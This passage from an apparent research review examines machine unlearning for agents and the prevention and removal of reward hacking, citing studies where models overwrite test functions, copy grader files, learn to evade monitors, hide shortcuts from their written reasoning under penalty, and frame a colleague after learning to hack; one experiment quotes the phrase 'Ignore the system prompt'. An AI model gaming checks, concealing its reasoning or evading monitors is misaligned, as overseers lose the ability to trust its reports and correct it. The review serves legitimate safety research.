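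GiRPO still produced far fewer exact copies than this version of NPO. A fairer test would combine NPO with GRPO on all tasks, including the Clean ones. A second test could compare GiRPO with ordinary GRPO that gives zero reward for any exact copy. That penalty might work when copies are common, but not when they are rare. If the agent repeats a forbidden run 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight runs contain a copy to penalize. GiRPO avoids this problem by supplying the forbidden run itself.

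Shi and Wang repeated the experiment with the "Heat" and "Cool" tasks, and with a mixture of 100 tasks drawn from all six types. They also tested GiRPO in WebShop, a simulated store with over 1.1 million products, where the agent searches for an item that meets a customer's requirements and buys it. For this test, they used a 7-billion-parameter model and chose 100 of 1,000 tasks as targets. Each cell in the table gives the results for the original agent, GRPO on other tasks only, and GiRPO.

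| Tasks with forbidden runs | Success | Exact match | Judged similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 91.1%, 93.0%, 87.6% | 26.6%, 13.5%, 3.7% | 79.2%, 75.7%, 60.3% |
| Cool | 83.7%, 88.6%, 86.5% | 19.7%, 13.1%, 3.6% | 76.4%, 71.1%, 61.7% |
| Mixture | 82.0%, 85.3%, 87.0% | 19.0%, 12.0%, 6.7% | 75.4%, 71.4%, 70.4% |
| WebShop | 68.1%, 62.4%, 76.2% | 19.4%, 15.5%, 3.9% | 86.5%, 85.6%, 79.5% |

Some of this apparent forgetting comes from further training. In the mixture, GRPO reduced exact match by 7.0 points without any request to forget, more than half of GiRPO's 12.3. Judged similarity fell by 4.0 points with GRPO and 5.0 with GiRPO. Any training that shifts the agent's habits will make exact copying less common. GiRPO clearly does more than further training alone when the forbidden runs all belong to one task type, but in the mixture the agent's strategy hardly changed.

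The higher success rates in WebShop and the mixture probably come mostly from the extra practice GiRPO gave the agent on the target tasks, rather than from forgetting. Extra training also seems to have raised the return in the Passage experiment.

### Successful and failed runs

Of the 650 forbidden runs in the Clean experiment, 595 had completed their task and 55 had failed. After unlearning, the agent still repeated an average of 9 of the 595 successful runs in each round of testing. It repeated none of the failed runs in five attempts per task. Shi and Wang conclude that successful runs are harder to remove because training has rewarded and strengthened them, while the agent already had difficulty repeating the failed ones.

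This seems plausible, but length may explain part of the difference. Failed runs are probably longer, since an agent that hasn't finished usually continues until it runs out of steps. An agent that repeats each step with a probability of 95% would repeat a 6-step run 74% of the time, but a 50-step run only 8% of the time. The evidence is also limited, because even if failed runs came back at the same rate as successful ones, we would expect only about four copies in 275 attempts. Knowing how often the original agent repeated each kind of run would help.

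GiRPO's reward for finishing the task may also make successful runs harder to unlearn. The agent earns the full reward for a run that differs from a forbidden successful run by as little as one action, whereas a near-copy of a failed run usually earns nothing.

Shi and Wang also report that success fell from 100% to 92.9% on tasks whose forbidden run had succeeded, and rose from 0% to 40% on tasks whose forbidden run had failed. They attribute the rise to the agent replacing a bad sequence with better ones. But the starting figures of 100% and 0% seem to result from how they sorted the tasks. The original agent's reported success rate of 91.54% matches 595 divided by 650, which suggests that the same runs provided both the baseline and the forget set.

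If so, rerunning the original agent would probably also have produced a success rate below 100% in one group and above 0% in the other. An agent that succeeds on a task half the time will sometimes fail on the recorded attempt and succeed on the next. The 40% therefore can't be attributed to unlearning without that rerun. The overall change, from 91.5% to 88.4%, is more informative.

### The same actions after a detour

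Shi and Wang's own example shows how easily an agent can avoid an exact match. These are the agent's actions in the alarm-clock task before and after unlearning:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the dresser | Go to drawer 3 |
| 2 | Take the alarm clock | Open drawer 3 |
| 3 | Go to the desk | Go to the dresser |
| 4 | Put the alarm clock on the desk | Take the alarm clock |
| 5 | | Go to the desk |
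| 6 | | Put the alarm clock on the desk |

After unlearning, the agent looks in an empty drawer and then performs all four forbidden actions in their original order. Exact match counts this as complete forgetting, even though the agent would still have done harm if one of those four actions had been harmful.

Under GiRPO, the agent has an incentive to make this kind of change, because a short detour avoids exactly copying the forbidden sequence and still earns the reward for finishing. Checking for the forbidden actions in the same order, with other actions allowed in between, would detect the detour. Shi and Wang don't report such a measure.

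Judged similarity should detect a detour, and it fell much less than exact match. After GiRPO, the Clean runs still scored 60.5%. It is hard to say whether this is too high, because every successful agent has to find the object, take it to a sink, clean it and put it in the right place, which limits how different two successful runs can be. An agent trained without the forbidden runs would be a useful reference. If its similarity to them were also about 60%, there would be little left to remove.

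A more serious problem is that none of the experiments, including those in the appendices, measures how often a harmful step appears in other tasks. In the microwave example, the danger was that the agent might run the microwave during a different task, such as carrying an egg to a desk. Shi and Wang report only success on other tasks, and an agent that ran the microwave on the way to the desk would still succeed.

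GiRPO lowers the probability of running the microwave after the history in the forbidden run. The egg task has a different history, so the effect there depends on how the network generalizes. It may generalize too little and leave the harmful step in place, or too much and make the agent avoid the microwave even when it needs to heat food. GiRPO also applies the same penalty to every action in the run, including the legitimate ones, because the request doesn't identify the harmful step.

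A direct test would be to plant the microwave step in some training runs and count how often it appears in unrelated tasks before and after unlearning. The success rate on the Heat tasks would show whether the agent could still use the microwave properly. CARVE, the method for teams of agents, has an advantage here because its unlearning request is written as a formula, so a monitor can find the forbidden pattern inside any sequence. GiRPO is easier to use when the operator has only a recording of the unwanted run and can't yet say what is wrong with it.

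Shi and Wang also leave it to future work to test whether further fine-tuning or a clever prompt can restore a sequence that GiRPO has removed, and to develop a membership inference attack for trajectories. Their results therefore show that the agent rarely reproduces the sequence exactly under normal conditions, but not that the sequence is gone.

### What carries over from earlier agents

Like TrajDeleter, GiRPO forgets whole trajectories and balances forgetting against retention. It applies its KL penalty only to tasks without a forbidden run, so the policy is free to change on tasks where it has to find an alternative. In Shi and Wang's comparison on WebShop, giving more weight to retained data helped two older methods, gradient ascent and NPO, preserve more of the agent's performance but weakened forgetting.

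Under GiRPO, the agent should still complete the target tasks, so it has to find another way of doing them. TrajDeleter and Ye and colleagues' environment unlearning instead aim to make the agent act badly. GiRPO therefore fits the non-reproduction criterion much better than the performance-loss criterion.

Some work on language-model agents keeps the older goal. In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) control the agent through its prompt because many operators can't change the model's weights. They train a smaller model to turn a request to forget into instructions that produce the desired behavior. When asked to forget a trajectory, the agent may still visit each place on the route, but not in the original order. To forget an environment, it is instructed to perform worse there.

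Shi and Wang tested their own version of this method on the Clean tasks. With one forbidden run in each prompt, exact match fell only from 33.9% to 29.4%, and adding "Ignore the system prompt" raised it to 31.2%. With 50 forbidden runs in a shared prompt, exact match fell to 16.2%, but success also dropped from 91.5% to 81.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the original method uses trained instructions and targets general rules as well as recorded sequences. Still, the results show why an operator with access to the weights might prefer to change them. Changing the weights alone may not be enough for agents that also store information in memory or look it up with tools. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem.

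### Using reinforcement learning to erase facts

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to remove facts that a model learned in ordinary language training. These methods share some algorithms with GiRPO, but the unwanted behavior is an answer to a question instead of a series of actions in an environment.

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, introduced a method called PURGE. To make a model forget the writer Stephen King, for example, the operator follows these steps:

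1. Ask the model questions about King and collect its answers.
2. Have another language model extract the names and concepts that identify him, check them by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive.
3. Ask each question several times. Give an answer a reward of 1 if it contains none of the forbidden terms, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model with GRPO.

If two of eight answers avoid the terms, those two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight mention King, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that question.

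The table shows results for a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the correct answer the model produced. Adversarial questions are designed to make the model reveal what it should have forgotten, and related questions are about nearby facts that it should keep.

| Model | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
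| Original | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.538 |
| NPO | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.457 |
| PURGE | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.525 |

PURGE did little damage to related knowledge, but it also forgot much less than NPO. Its main advantages were more fluent answers and a forget set with up to 46 times fewer tokens than the other methods used. In further tests on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the larger models retained more of the unwanted information. GiRPO may face the same difficulty with agents much larger than those Shi and Wang tested.

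The binary reward is simple enough for a program to check, but it gives a model no credit for reducing ten forbidden terms to one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) replaced it with *e*^(−*n*/τ), where *n* is the number of forbidden terms and τ controls how quickly the reward falls. With τ = 2, an answer with one term gets 0.61 and an answer with four gets 0.14. They report that the new reward produced similar forgetting up to three times faster. But after 1,500 training steps, the binary reward had produced slightly more forgetting, scoring 0.365 on direct questions against 0.382 (lower scores mean more forgetting).

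PURGE has much the same weakness as exact match. A model can avoid every listed term and still describe King recognizably, just as an agent can avoid copying a sequence exactly by opening a drawer first. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci acknowledge that PURGE suppresses words and may not erase the knowledge behind them. Reward hacking also involves satisfying a check without achieving its purpose, so a reward for forgetting needs the same scrutiny as any other reward.

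Unlearning a fact and unlearning a trajectory differ most in what the model should do instead. A model can decline to answer a question about a forbidden fact. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) first train a model to refuse questions about the forbidden subject, then use reinforcement learning to stop it from refusing too much. The model earns a reward for refusing a question about Stephen King and for answering a similar one about J. K. Rowling. Refusal isn't a good alternative in trajectory unlearning, because an agent that refuses to move the alarm clock has failed its task.

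The paired questions could still be useful for agents. An operator could pair the alarm-clock task, where running the microwave gets a low reward, with a request to heat an egg, which requires it. The agent would then have to learn when to use the microwave, not just to avoid one recorded sequence or the microwave altogether.

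## Removing reward hacking learned in training

A coding agent that earns points whenever its program passes the tests may discover that rewriting the tests is easier than writing the program. This is reward hacking, and it differs from the habits in earlier sections because the agent learns it from the reward itself. There is no poisoned run to delete, because the agent produced the trick on its own and each success made it more likely.

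The retrained reference is easy to define. It is the policy that the same training would have produced with the flaw in the reward fixed, and researchers who plant the flaw themselves can train one for comparison. An operator who notices the flaw in time can prevent reward hacking by changing the training, but one who notices it later has to remove the behavior from a finished policy. Most of the evidence concerns prevention and doesn't necessarily apply to removal. For example, a penalty that keeps a rare trick rare may not work on a policy that already uses the trick in most of its answers.

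### A coding exercise with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on programming exercises from the website LeetCode. Before training, the model solved about 20% of them. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution. The model was not told that if it defined its own function with that name, its version would replace the real one and could approve any solution.

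The untrained model almost never tried to exploit the loophole. After training with GRPO, the group-based method from the previous section, hacks outnumbered correct answers in all ten runs. In an earlier version of the experiment, the trained model hacked on 79% of test problems. Wong and colleagues measure the model's real coding ability separately, with the loophole closed.

### Prevention: penalizing or dropping suspicious answers

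A monitor can flag suspected hacks during training. It may be a second language model that reads each answer, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained. The operator can then subtract a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer or exclude the answer from training.

In the team's first experiments, with three runs per method, penalties based on a perfect monitor kept hacking near zero and dropping kept it at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that coded better than one trained without the loophole. Combining a probe with a penalty also prevented hacking in all three runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), which added a medical chat task, reports that the best methods performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

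The follow-up used ten runs per method and trained for twice as long. Simple penalties failed in most runs, and the model's coding scores ended up close to those of the untrained model. One reason the penalties failed is that a model can learn to evade the monitor that penalizes it, even if the monitor was accurate at the start. The follow-up also used a probe trained on other kinds of data, whereas the earlier probe was trained on examples of this loophole. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from this environment, it suppressed hacking again. So a penalty works much better when the operator already knows what the hack looks like.

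The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time, its errors are random, and all code compiles. A successful hack earns 3.5 before any penalty. With a penalty of 3, it earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. The monitor also wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, which lowers their average reward. The table compares the average rewards for a model that solves 20% of the problems.

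| Penalty | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 | −1.90 | 0.50 |

A penalty of 3 doesn't make honest attempts more rewarding than hacking until the model gets better at the problems. Wong and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt earns a reward of about 1.25 once the model solves 35% of them. In their experiments, light penalties didn't reduce hacking. But when they doubled the penalty and scaled it with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers.

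Dropping flagged answers avoids that kind of pressure, but it doesn't discourage hacking. In the early experiments, hacking slowly increased even with a perfect monitor. The model sometimes redefined the test function and also solved the problem correctly. Those answers stayed in the training data and reinforced the habit of redefining the function.

Wong and colleagues then combined more sensitive monitors with easier problems, using either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped answers. In the medical chat, patients suggest a diagnosis that is wrong half the time, and the model earns partial reward for agreeing when it is wrong. Hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that reward, and performance fell by at most 1.2 points. In a task where the model could earn more by adding invented facts to biographies, the judge cut hacking by 86 points,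 but the probe cut it by only 9. They still conclude that no method fully mitigated hacking without affecting performance.

### Prevention: asking for the hack

In inoculation prompting, the operator tells the model in every training prompt to exploit a loophole in the reward, then removes that instruction after training. Hacks still earn reward during training, but the method is meant to teach the model to hack only when asked.

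In the Qwen3-4B experiments, the protection was modest and varied a lot. Some models hacked little without the instruction, while others had learned to hack almost completely. The most protective wording described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced coding performance the most. An operator who can describe the loophole that precisely could usually close it instead.

Results were better in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for reward hacking. Inoculation and penalties both brought hacking below 20%, and inoculation did so faster. But with inoculation, the model's real performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered, whereas with penalties it kept improving. Filtering hacked examples out of the data the model imitated before reinforcement learning worked best, keeping hacking near zero throughout.

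Even when inoculation works, the model has performed the hack thousands of times in training. Restoring the inoculation instruction would presumably bring the hack back, so good behavior on ordinary prompts isn't evidence that the model never learned it.

### Prevention: changing the reward from inside the model

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, penalize a pattern of internal activity instead of particular answers. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations outside programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes somebody closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the second describes them fixing it properly. They averaged the difference in the model's activity between the two sentences over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, then checked it on the other 20. An answer's shortcut score measures how far the model's activity for that answer points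 in this direction.

The method compares each score with the scores of the other attempts at the same task. If *z* is the number of standard deviations above the group's average, the reward *r* becomes

$$r'=\begin{cases} r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big) & \text{if } z>0\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With the paper's setting of α = 2, a hack that earned 3.5 and scores one standard deviation above average ends up with −1.6. Even an answer barely above average loses its whole reward, because σ(0) is 0.5. In a group without any hacks, this would happen to about half the answers. Yet the rule made little difference when the training environment had no loophole. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of test problems with the rule and 15.2% without it. Perhaps the lost rewards were close enough to random to average out.

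The paper also describes the score as coming from the last token of the *prompt*. Every attempt at a task has the same prompt, so every attempt would get the same score and every *z* would be 0. The implementation presumably takes the score from the answer instead.

| Model | Training | Answers that hack | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No intervention | 79.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Shortcut score | 18.1% | 20.1% |
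| Phi-4-mini | No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | Shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No intervention | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Penalty from a judge | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Shortcut score | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The shortcut score did best on both measures, but a judge with a very general prompt came fairly close in suppressing hacks. All the models still hacked in at least 15% of answers when the loophole was open, which is a high rate for hacking that is considered prevented.

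Wu and Tang also tried erasing the shortcut direction from the model's activations while it wrote its training answers. This left hacking at 72% for Phi-4-mini and 53% for Llama. The method resembles the shield in the robots' Passage task, which blocked actions without giving the policy a training signal to change.

### Prevention: better tasks and tests

Models are more likely to hack when honest reward is scarce. On an easier set of problems, hacking appeared in 60% of Wong and colleagues' runs without a monitor, compared with 100% on the hard set, and started about 70 steps later. Wu and Tang similarly found that Phi-4-mini kept to honest solutions on easier problems, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still began hacking. Both models began hacking sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count in each training step.

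Better tests also help. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix bugs in software projects. They checked 17,861 tasks and found that a plausible but wrong fix earned full reward in nearly a third. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 of these tasks and trained one model with the old tests and one with the new.

The model with the old tests seemed to learn faster, mastering 41% of its tasks by step 250, compared with 29% for the model with stronger tests. But on a separate benchmark, the model with stronger tests scored 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350. Each result comes from a single run, but this is still the most practical finding on prevention here, because better tests don't require anyone to recognize a hack while it happens.

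### Removal: correcting the reward a model has learned

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, study how to remove reward hacking from chat models that have already been trained with human feedback. In this training, a reward model predicts which answers people prefer, and the chat model learns to give answers that it scores highly. If the reward model favors length, the chat model learns to pad its answers.

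IR³ works out what the chat model appears to have been rewarded for, without access to the reward model. Training with a reward *R* and a KL penalty of strength β makes high-reward answers more common, in a way that can be inverted:

$$R(x,\tau)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_E(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Here π₀ is the model before this training, π_E is the model after it, and τ is an answer to prompt *x*. The method goes as follows:

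1. For each prompt, mix one answer from the trained model with four from the original, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network's score is the inferred reward.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, the tool that SOUL applied to robot policies, to split the score into contributions from separate features.
3. Collect 100 to 500 answers that are known hacks. Flag every feature that raises their score by more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution.
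4. Train the model further on a corrected reward.

Suppose a padding feature usually contributes 0.2 to an answer's reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but contributes 0.5 in hacked answers. IR³ flags it because 0.5 is three standard deviations above normal. A helpfulness feature that rises from 1.0 to 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, stays in the reward because it rose by only half a standard deviation.

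For the last step, the operator can leave the flagged features out, subtract their contribution, or cap it. A cheaper option is to fine-tune the model on the cleanest of its own answers, which gave about 80% of the benefit at half the computing cost. Subtraction worked best on most measures:

| Measure | Before | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the flawed reward and true quality | 1.86 | 0.41 |
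| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 91.2% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the repair was selective, because the model became less cautious only where caution was pointless. The comparison with other methods is less convincing because most of them, such as a stronger KL penalty or a length penalty, change the original training to try to prevent the hack rather than remove it afterwards. A fairer control would give the finished model the same amount of extra training with a better reward model. The method also requires knowing in advance what the hack looks like, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge.

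None of their experiments involve agents that act over many steps. Inferring the reward may also be unnecessary for an agent that overwrites its tests, because the operator knows the flaw and can fix the environment directly.

### Does further training remove the habit?

Once the operator has closed the loophole, hacks no longer earn full reward, so continued training in the same environment should make them rarer. Wu and Tang's training runs come close to testing this. In the first ten steps, their models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new checks. These attempts earned little reward, so the models mostly stopped making them and tried to solve the problems. Around step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that always passed. This happened in all five runs of both models.

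This suggests that an unrewarded hack can fade within a few dozen steps. But the loophole stayed open throughout, and the models resumed hacking once they found a version that earned reward. Someone who audited them at step 20 might have concluded that they had unlearned the hack.

Training on unrelated tasks is less promising, because reinforcement learning disturbs older behavior so little, as Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor*.

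Arctic-SWE looks like a counterexample. Liu and colleagues permanently retire a task from training once all eight attempts at it succeed. They tested the agent on 300 retired tasks from each of three datasets at step 350 and again at step 500.

| Retired tasks from | 4B model, step 350 → 500 | 9B model, step 350 → 500 |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 → 0.851 | 0.973 → 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench | 0.946 → 0.845 | 0.963 → 0.951 |
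| Scale-SWE | 0.968 → 0.852 | 0.970 → 0.967 |

The smaller model lost about ten points in 150 steps, while the larger one lost almost nothing. Some of the smaller model's loss came from formatting. On the R2E-Gym tasks, the number of runs that broke the required format or ran out of space rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, and each of these runs scores −1. If the 25 additional runs would all have succeeded otherwise, they account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. The rest is probably because the model became worse at fixing the bugs.

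The two findings are compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues tie forgetting to how far the policy moves, and a long run without a KL penalty may move a small model a long way. Liu and colleagues don't report that distance, so this is a guess. A score of 0.85 is still far from removal. If a hack faded at the same rate, the agent would still use it most of the time and would have lost useful skills as well.

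The training reward counted retired tasks as solved, so it fell by only 3.4% while the model's benchmark score fell by 13.4%. An operator has to test for a habit directly to know whether it is fading.

### What else the model may have learned

A model that learns to hack may also pick up other behaviors that need to be removed. In an experiment by Anthropic, models that learned to hack coding tests also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced this experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models were taught about the hacks either through the prompt, which included a request not to use them, or through about 70,000 synthetic documents.

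The models reliably hacked when the prompt described hacking. With documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. Misbehavior beyond hacking was uneven. The most misaligned model in the document experiments misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of cases across six tests, but almost all of that came from one test of whether it would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time. A comparison model trained without any hacks also became slightly more likely to misbehave.

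Golechha and colleagues reproduce the harm but don't report a way to remove it. Their result still affects what an operator should check afterwards, because if hacking has changed how a model treats colleagues, closing the loophole and counting hacks wouldn't reveal that change.

### Suppression that looks like removal

A drop in the shortcuts a model openly discusses can mislead an operator. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

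If the percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, 89 appeared in its written reasoning and 11 were hidden. Afterwards, about 35 appeared and 20 were hidden. The total fell by roughly 45%, but hidden shortcuts almost doubled. If the percentages are shares of all tasks instead, hidden shortcuts more than tripled, and the total fell only if the model had openly taken shortcuts in more than 41% of tasks before the penalty. Either way, an audit based on the model's written reasoning would have overstated the improvement. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

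A KL penalty can have a similar effect, although it has a different purpose. When Golechha and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with one, the model still learned to hack, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Many of the unlearning methods in earlier sections use a KL penalty to protect other skills, so their users should check what the agent does rather than rely on its explanation.

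Low hacking rates can also depend on easy tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 language models on multi-step work with files and code. One agent, which was supposed to search a large log for certain records, instead copied the answers from a file meant for the grader. Restricting such opportunities reduced hacks by 87.7% without lowering task success. This is a good defense, but it is little evidence of what the agent would do if it found another opportunity to hack.

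DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and early training but then learned mainly through reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9%. Given the number of tasks in the benchmark, these rates probably mean 1 and 25 hacks in 180 attempts.

Models that almost never hacked on the standard tasks hacked more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses hacking only when they can find an honest solution. This fits the coding experiments, in which models hacked most when they could solve few problems. A removal test should therefore include tasks that the agent can barely solve, leave the loophole open, and count how often the agent exploits it rather than rely on what the agent writes about it.

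## Testing whether a removed behavior returns

Environment inference, TrajAuditor and CARVE's search for worst-case situations all examine a policy once, soon after unlearning. A behavior that was absent then can return if the agent continues to train, consults notes it made earlier, or looks up information that its weights no longer hold. It can also return if somebody retrains the agent on purpose.

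### New data that carry the old behavior

Some robots keep learning after deployment by training on their own successful runs. If a robot's policy learned from data that somebody later asks to delete, the runs it recorded after learning from that data still carry its influence. Ding and colleagues call this the influence echo. Suppose a demonstration taught a robot to reach for a bowl from the left, and the robot then recorded a hundred successful runs in which it did so. Deleting the demonstration leaves those runs in the dataset, and a policy retrained on them will learn the same movement.

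To trace the echo, the server that combines the robots' updates gives each version of the shared policy an influence score γ. The score is 1 in the round when the forget set enters training, and then changes by the rule

$$\gamma_{t+1}=(1-\beta_t)\,\gamma_t+\beta_t\,d_t$$

where β is the relative size of the round's update and *d* is the average score of the data the robots trained on. A run recorded by version *t* gets the score ηγₜ. The factor η, which Ding and colleagues set to 0.6, is an upper limit on how strongly a policy shapes the data it collects.

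For example, suppose each robot has 10 clean demonstrations with a score of 0 and adds 10 runs per round, and β is 0.5.

| Round | Policy's score | Score of new runs | Average score of all data | Next policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | (0 + 6) / 20 = 0.30 | 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.39 | (0 + 6 + 3.9) / 30 = 0.33 | 0.325 + 0.165 = 0.49 |

The data's average score rises in the second round, although nobody has used the forget set again. If the robots had trained only on the clean demonstrations, the policy's score would have halved each round.

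Ding and colleagues' method, MUTE, has three steps:

1. **Trace.** The server goes back through its log of policy versions and updates and computes the scores. The robots' recordings stay where they are.
2. **Erase.** The robot that holds the forget set applies NPO, the gentler version of gradient ascent, while preserving its behavior on retained data. Every later update loses its component along the weight directions that matter most for forgetting. An update of 3 along such a direction and 4 along another would become 0 and 4. The robots also stop training on any run with a score of 0.15 or more, which MUTE calls quarantine.
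3. **Audit.** The server keeps testing the policy and schedules more erasure if the behavior returns.

Runs with scores between 0.05 and 0.15 stay in training with a weight of 1 minus their score. This makes little difference, since the weight never falls below 0.85.

The audit uses two scores. The behavioral leakage index, or BLI, is a membership test. It takes every pair of one deleted trajectory *x* from the forget set *F* and one trajectory *x′* from a held-out set *O*, and counts how often the policy has the lower loss on the deleted one:

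$$\mathrm{BLI}=\frac{\big|\{(x,x')\in F\times O:\ \ell(x)<\ell(x')\}\big|}{|F|\,|O|}$$

A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give. The influence regeneration rate, or IRR, measures how often the policy reproduces the deleted behavior in each of the *K* rounds after the request, as a fraction of how often it did so before:

$$\mathrm{IRR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\frac{\text{success at the deleted behavior in round } t}{\text{success before the request}}$$

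If the robot showed the behavior in 40% of runs before the request and in 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% over the next four rounds, the IRR is (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.375. An average like this can hide the fact that the behavior is still becoming more frequent.

### What the oracle's score implies

Ding and colleagues tested MUTE on ten tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for a simulated robot arm, and divided the tasks among five robots. They fine-tuned two vision-language-action policies, MiniVLA with 1 billion parameters and π0 with 3 billion. The deletion request came after five rounds of training, and the robots continued for eight more. For comparison, they trained an oracle without the forget set or any runs from policies that had learned from it. The table gives the IRR.

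| Policy and request | Retraining | Best of five other methods | MUTE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA, some trajectories | 0.931 | 0.844 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| MiniVLA, one robot's data | 0.802 | 0.702 | 0.118 | 0.160 |
| MiniVLA, one task | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| π0, some trajectories | 0.645 | 0.466 | 0.401 | 0.443 |
| π0, one robot's data | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.177 |
| π0, one task | 0.810 | 0.587 | 0.068 | 0.105 |

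Retraining failed because it used all the remaining data, including runs that the deleted data had shaped. It even failed to remove a whole task, which suggests that some of the robots' own runs of that task remained. A control experiment supports this explanation. When retraining kept only 20% of the affected runs, the IRR for the deleted task was still 0.989, but it was zero when retraining instead used the oracle's replays from the same states.

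The oracle's score of 0.623 means that it reproduced the "forgotten" behavior almost two thirds as often as the original policy, even though it was never trained on the deleted trajectories. Other demonstrations of the same task probably taught it similar movements. Ding and colleagues treat an IRR of zero as ideal, but under the retraining criterion the target should be the oracle's score. By that standard, retraining and MUTE missed by almost the same amount, with retraining 0.308 too high and MUTE 0.306 too low. MUTE left the robot worse at the behavior than one never trained on the deleted data, and this difference can itself reveal the deletion.

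In the other five rows, MUTE is within 0.05 of the oracle, which is better evidence for the method than its low scores alone. When the request covered one MiniVLA robot's data, the behavior stayed at zero for five rounds and reached 18% by the end, the same as for the oracle, so that much of it would have appeared anyway.

The leakage index has the same problem with its target. For deleted trajectories on MiniVLA, the oracle scored 0.322, well below the supposed ideal of 0.5, and MUTE scored 0.659. MUTE's policy therefore still fitted the deleted trajectories much better than the oracle did, even though it reproduced the behavior only half as often, which looks more like suppression than removal. When retraining had to remove a whole task from MiniVLA, its leakage of 0.295 was close to the oracle's 0.315, so an operator who ran only the membership test would have approved the policy, but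 the behavior came back completely.

The tracing rule contributes less than its role in the method suggests. It gives every run from the same policy version the same score, whether or not the run resembles the deleted behavior. When Ding and colleagues used the scores to rank runs by how much the forget set had affected them, the ranking was barely better than chance, scoring 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Ranking runs by comparing how likely each was under different policies scored 0.80.

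MUTE works because its threshold is so low that it quarantines almost every run recorded since the forget set entered training. Raising the threshold to 0.45, which would readmit the runs from round 2 in the example above, increased the IRR for deleted trajectories to 0.84. Without any quarantine, the IRR was between 0.67 and 0.78. An operator could probably do about as well without tracing, by quarantining every run recorded since the forget set entered training.

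Discarding so much data can hurt other skills. After MUTE removed one robot's data from MiniVLA, success on the retained tasks was 40.5%, compared with 49.3% for the oracle and 56.2% after retraining.

### Memory that outlives the deleted record

Language-model agents can also resume a removed behavior without further training, because they store information outside their weights. During a long session, an agent writes summaries and plans, and its software caches the intermediate results of reading earlier text. Deleting the original record leaves these in place.

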